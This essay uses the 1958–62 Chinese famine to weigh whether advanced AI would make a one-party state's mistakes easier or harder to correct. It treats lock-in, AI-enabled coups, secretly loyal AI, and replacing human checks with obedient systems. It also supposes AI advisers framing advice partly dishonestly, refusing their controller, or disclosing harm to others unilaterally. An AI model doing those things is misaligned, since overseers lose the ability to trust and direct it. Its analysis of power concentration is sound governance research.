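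The argument that AI would help a one-party state correct such a mistake assumes that the Leap failed mainly because planners could not process enough information. That explains some of the damage. A planner with a good model of local soils would not have told peasants in Guizhou to dig trenches so deep that they needed ropes. But Beijing did not need advanced AI to learn the size of the harvest, which clerks with paper forms had counted well enough in 1957.

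A superintelligence must also be able to run an economy from the centre. OscarD later became less sure that it could, because the future economy may be so complicated that markets still work better. In reply, Wei Dai expected local systems to keep processing information, but thought each would be a copy of the central AI or share its values, since this avoids the waste of conflicting incentives. In 1958, that would have meant replacing every county secretary with a copy of the AI advising Mao. The copies would have had no careers to protect and much less reason to inflate yields, but they would all have made the same misjudgements.

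Finally, the ruler must follow the advice, and OscarD gives no argument that a ruler would. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun had opposed Mao's plans for faster growth before the Leap began, and he made them confess that they had been wrong.

In a related discussion, one participant offered another argument for optimism, saying that we can learn little about future abuses from the Leap because its leaders meant well, and that mistakes should become rarer as a government gains knowledge and capacity. Another replied that a government that has done great harm by accident may well do so again, and that the harm matters more than the motive.

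More knowledge prevents some mistakes, but China's government lost knowledge between 1957 and 1959, largely because it purged statisticians, rejected their methods and frightened the cadres who reported to it. Greater capacity can also make a mistake larger. The party put almost all villagers into communes within a few months, whereas a weaker government would have done the same damage in fewer places.

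The reply has its own weakness, since the same party has ruled for more than sixty years since the famine without another. One accident says little about how often a government will have them. The famine is better evidence of how long this kind of government can take to stop one. Both matter for the total harm:

expected deaths per century = serious errors per century × deaths per year × years before correction

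The figures in this table are invented.

| Government | Serious errors per century | Deaths per year | Years before correction | Expected deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 5 million | 3 | 30 million |
| AI makes errors rarer | 0.2 | 5 million | 3 | 3 million |
| AI makes errors rarer but correction slower | 0.2 | 5 million | 30 | 30 million |

The optimists' claims are mostly about how often errors happen. Those claims could be correct and the optimists could still misjudge the danger, because AI might also make it easier for a ruler to persist in a mistake.

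On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter diodio_yang suggests that advanced AI could make a ruler's mistakes harder to correct. Citizens would find it almost impossible to challenge decisions backed by a superintelligence, and the ruler could borrow its authority to act more boldly. Mao used science in a similar way when he cited Qian Xuesen's calculation. Qian was wrong, but the worry applies even if the AI answers every question correctly. A ruler could ask it how to carry out a plan, get an excellent answer, and announce that the AI had approved the plan.

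A comment on *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* quotes a more direct comparison from a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. The report likens China's drive to lead the world in AI by 2030 to earlier government campaigns that ended in tragedy, including the Leap. It also cites censorship of information about accidents. But the report is about accidents in AI development, and the comparison is loose. Chinese AI companies have customers who notice when a product does not work, whereas nobody in 1958 could reject a false harvest figure.

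### Errors of fact and errors of aim

Whether an aligned AI would help depends on why the ruler is doing harm. He may want people to eat but be wrong about the harvest, the grain stocks or the effects of his policy, which is an error of fact. Or he may know that people are starving and prefer to continue, which is an error of aim.

Participants in an older online discussion each had one of these in mind. One found it hard to imagine Mao getting a computer to confirm that peasants could live on starvation rations, unless he was trying to be wrong. Another answered that hunger had served a purpose, because peasants who could feed themselves were hard for a centralising state to control. Many historians would accept something like the second account for Stalin in 1932–33. It fits Mao much less well, since the Xinyang report shook him and he then asked for more evidence against his own policies.

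| Type of AI | The ruler is wrong about the facts | The ruler knows and prefers the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Warns him and helps to reverse the policy | Carries out the policy more efficiently |
| Refuses to help starve people | Limits the harm until he learns the facts | Slows the policy, unless he can use people or another AI |
| Discloses the harm to others | Prevents ministers from hiding it from him | Helps only if the others can safely oppose him |

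An AI aligned with a ruler like Stalin would make a famine worse. It would find the last hidden sacks of grain and catch the peasants who tried to flee, and it would keep going when a human collector might lose the will to continue.

In the autumn of 1959, Mao wanted the peasants to eat and the Leap to continue, and he avoided finding out that he could not have both. An AI that simply followed his orders would have searched every village for hidden grain and taken what it found, whereas one that pursued his wider aims would have told him that the grain did not exist and that millions would die if the collectors kept taking grain.

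An AI adviser might also have offered Mao a way to retreat without embarrassment. In late 1960 Chen Yun asked for grain imports without asking Mao to admit that the Leap had failed, and Mao agreed. An AI could have drafted the same proposal a year earlier, perhaps presenting it as relief for bad weather, as in 1954. This would have been partly dishonest, but it could have saved a great many people. Helping a ruler back down is a better reason for optimism than superhuman planning, because that is the step that failed at Lushan. But the ruler would still have to let the AI raise the subject, and after one unwelcome warning he could restrict it to procurement.

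Some AI systems might refuse such orders. A crude rule against taking food from hungry villages would have been dangerous in 1959, because the towns depended on grain procured from the countryside. A minimum ration would have worked better. In the imaginary country where two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons, fixed quotas leave region A with 94 tons in a bad year. If the AI refuses to collect grain that would take a region below 100 tons, region A keeps 100, region B still keeps 107 and the city gets about 128 instead of 134, so everyone has enough.

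To apply this rule, the AI would need an accurate measure of the harvest, but it would not have to judge the ruler's motives. The rule would also work only if the state depended on the AI, since a ruler with enough human collectors could ignore its refusal. An AI that refuses its controller is no longer aligned with him in the sense assumed here, unless he accepted the limit in advance. He might accept it if he expected never to reach it.

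An AI could instead disclose the harm by sending its estimate of hunger to the whole Central Committee or to the public. Disclosure within the party would not have been enough in 1959, since everyone at Lushan had read Peng Dehuai's letter and the leaders sided with Mao anyway. Publishing the estimate might have done more, because foreign governments could have offered grain. But rulers would have good reason to fear a system that might raise false alarms or reveal military secrets, so a Leninist party is unlikely to build one on purpose.

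### What happens when the ruler needs fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and this has limited what they could do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this limit in the police and the army. A government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, and soldiers and officers can refuse orders. The threat of revolt reinforces both checks. AI weakens all of these checks, because automated forces do not refuse orders and a state with good enough surveillance might stop protests before they have any effect.

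Soldiers were not the most important check in China. The table shows what different groups did during the famine and what would change if AI did their work.

| Group | What they did in 1959–62 | With obedient AI in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Village cadres | Some hid grain for neighbours; others beat villagers to get it | No beatings without orders, but no hidden grain |
| Provincial officials | Inflated harvests, then quietly returned some grain | Accurate figures, but no secret relief |
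| Inspectors and bodyguards | Told Mao what his officials had concealed | Faster news, if the ruler wants it |
| Farmers | Grew less food as they weakened | Harvests that do not depend on farmers' health |
| Soldiers | Obeyed, though most came from villages | No risk of mutiny |

Some of these changes would have saved lives. Human cadres exaggerated the harvests and tortured people for grain, and AI administrators given honest instructions would have done neither. The leaders also do not seem to have worried much about revolt during the famine, so that threat is easy to overstate.

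The largest loss would be the check that farmers unintentionally provided by growing the food. Starving people grew less grain, and the leadership had to act once the towns also began to run out of food. These shortages probably did more to change the policy than any protest. If machines had grown the grain, deliveries could have continued no matter how many villagers died.

Machines that grow plenty of food would also make a famine like that of 1959 much less likely, since the state would have no reason to take grain from hungry people. The danger would be other mistakes that harm people whose work the state no longer needs. Joseph_Chu, another commenter on OscarD's post, thinks the party would share the wealth because it is still nominally communist. OscarD expects the party to care enough about its people to do so, but is unsure and worries that a state may neglect people who are neither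 economically useful nor able to vote. The famine supports this worry, since the party had come to power with the peasants' support and still gave its guaranteed rations to the towns.

AI would also reduce a ruler's need for colleagues. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a traditional coup needs many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might carry one out alone. A ruler could hold on to power with equally little help. When Mao withdrew from daily government, he had to leave it to Liu Shaoqi, who used the position to change policy. With AI administrators, Mao could have withdrawn without giving anyone that opportunity.

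The loss is clearest with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and that it is an open question whether automated forces can leave room for people to disobey. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons.

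### Lock-in

A ruler's death gives his successors a chance to abandon his mistakes. AI might remove that chance through lock-in, which means fixing a regime's aims so firmly that nobody can later change them. In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything the human mind can do would let a regime preserve its aims for millions of years or longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends their paper as the best extended discussion of lock-in.

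The regime would first train an AI that understands its aims in detail. A written constitution can't preserve aims this well, because later generations reinterpret the words. Engineers would then store exact copies of the AI in many places and replace any that had changed. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted in a given year. If the regime keeps three copies and restores them by majority vote, the chance that two fail in the same year is about three in a million, provided the failures are independent. When something unforeseen happened, officials would ask the stored AI how the original aims applied. AI police and soldiers with the same aims would protect the system from rebels and foreign armies.

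*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies of one perfectly loyal model. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares such an institution to a United States that consulted the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, about its constitution. It also says that death naturally limits how long power lasts, and that medicine might one day remove this limit.

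Under Mao, the party could correct errors of fact, though only after a terrible delay, but it had to wait for his death to change his aims. The leadership cut procurement, imported grain and closed the communal kitchens while he was alive. But he rejected household farming in 1962, and the party allowed it across the country only after he died in 1976. It cleared Peng Dehuai in 1978. If an AI trained on Mao's views had had the final say on party doctrine, it could have blocked both later decisions.

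Locked-in aims can be good. If a state permanently aimed to feed everyone, its AI would correct any policy that failed to do so. But a ruler might also lock in a particular policy, or his own authority to decide whether the policy had failed. Exact copying would preserve that mistake too.

Another commenter, titotal, objected that OscarD treated the party's values as fixed, although China's leaders have changed their outlook several times in a century and powerful AI would change the economy that shapes them. OscarD replied that rulers could use superintelligence to prevent such change unless they chose to welcome it. That answers the objection only if the rulers act before their own views shift. They may not have long to decide. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that AI begins to improve explosively within ten years at more than one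 in three, based on judgement rather than calculation. If that leads to very rapid technological progress, many ways of making power last would arrive in quick succession. A party that had to choose its permanent institutions within a few years might do so before it had tried them, as it did with the communes.

OscarD also suggests that total security could help, because rulers repress people out of fear of losing power. A party that nobody could overthrow might therefore tolerate protest and criticism. This would ease the dictator's dilemma, because officials could report failures to a ruler who had nothing to fear from them. OscarD concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when firmly in control. Pride can also make a ruler punish critics who pose no threat. Mao's behaviour does not support the idea either. He purged Peng in 1959, when his colleagues were too frightened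 to oppose him, and accepted some blame in 1962, when the failure of the Leap had weakened him.

### Whether the party has learned since 1962

As *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025) points out, the party today is very different from what it was at its worst. It gave up the communes, brought back markets and presided over one of the fastest rises in living standards in history. It can also reverse a failing policy. In December 2022, soon after street protests, the government abandoned its strict "zero-COVID" lockdowns, which local governments could hardly afford any longer.

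Other corrections have taken much longer. The government kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015, although the birth rate had been too low to replace the population since the early 1990s. It faced no shortage in the cities like the one that had forced it to change policy in 1960. In 2018 the legislature removed the president's two-term limit, which the party had introduced after Mao to prevent lifelong rule. In a reply to Tomás B., Erich Grunewald cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a reason to expect the world to hear less about dangerous AI mistakes in China than in the United States.

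The party has clearly learned not to take grain from starving farmers. There is less evidence that officials can now safely tell a leader that his main policy is failing, and few younger officials can study what went wrong when officials tried this in 1959 while the provincial archives stay closed.

### Companies and other governments

Concentrated power over AI would be dangerous outside a one-party state too. In the discussion that Tomás B. began, sanyer argues that superintelligence would give whichever group controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and so undermine the checks that make a democracy work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar risk, unlikely but very serious, that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

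A company's leader, like a government's, could replace staff with AI loyal only to him or her. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who fear that somebody will build AI that is secretly loyal to one person. They consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially those who have already replaced their staff in this way. Such a company would have lost the employees who might object or tell a newspaper, its equivalent of honest cadres. The people it harmed would have no vote in its decisions, much as Bengalis had no vote in British elections in 1943.

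Power can be concentrated without causing a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully asks anyone who predicts one to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, including when the AI does exactly what its operators intend. The failure of correction is easier to explain in China, because the party already controls the courts, the press and the army. An American president or company head would first have to get past institutions that still work, at least in part. The risk in America would match China's only after those institutions had failed, and nobody knows how well they would resist.

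### Safeguards a Leninist party could accept

Several arrangements would make correction more likely, but the ones that would have helped most in 1959 are the hardest for a Leninist party to accept.

| Safeguard | What it could have done in 1959 | Could a Leninist party accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Shown the real harvest before the collectors set out | Yes, to check lower officials; reluctantly, to judge the centre |
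| Reversible decisions | Limited the communes to a few counties for a year | Yes |
| Published AI advice | Shown every leader that Mao had been warned | Perhaps within the leadership; hardly to the public |
| Protected dissent | Let officials repeat Peng's criticisms | Only on questions the party has not yet decided |
| Rival centres of power | Given someone the authority to overrule Mao | No |

Making decisions reversible is the most promising approach, because it does not challenge anyone's authority. After Mao's death the party tried many reforms, including household farming, in a few places before extending them. It could likewise keep its use of AI reversible by retaining officials who can take over a task and by giving each system authority for a limited time. If an order lapses after a year unless the leaders renew it, they can end a failed policy by doing nothing, which is far easier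 than announcing that they were wrong. Households could also keep several months' food of their own, so that no single mistake in the plan would leave them with nothing.

Publishing the AI's advice would work best if it happened automatically. If the ruler decided case by case, he would publish the AI's praise and withhold its warnings, and every leak would look like disloyalty. A party might accept a rule that all Politburo members receive the same forecasts at the same time, so that each member would at least know the others had seen them too.

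Dissent is harder to protect. In 1959 party rules already allowed a Politburo member to write to the chairman, as Liu later admitted, but nobody could enforce those rules against Mao. AI could pass on criticism without the critic's name, but it could probably also identify the writer from his style. The leaders could also order one AI to argue against every major policy. It would have no career to lose, but it would not protect the officials who agreed with it.

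A party that allowed rival centres of power outside its control would no longer be Leninist, but a Leninist party could divide power within its leadership. For example, it could require several members of the Politburo's Standing Committee to approve any major order to the AI. Foreign governments might also press for human control of weapons, and Beijing could agree if its rivals accepted the same terms. But dividing formal power would have changed little at Lushan, where the leaders had the votes to stop Mao but were afraid to use them. They would have needed to vote in secret, using a system that Mao could not inspect.
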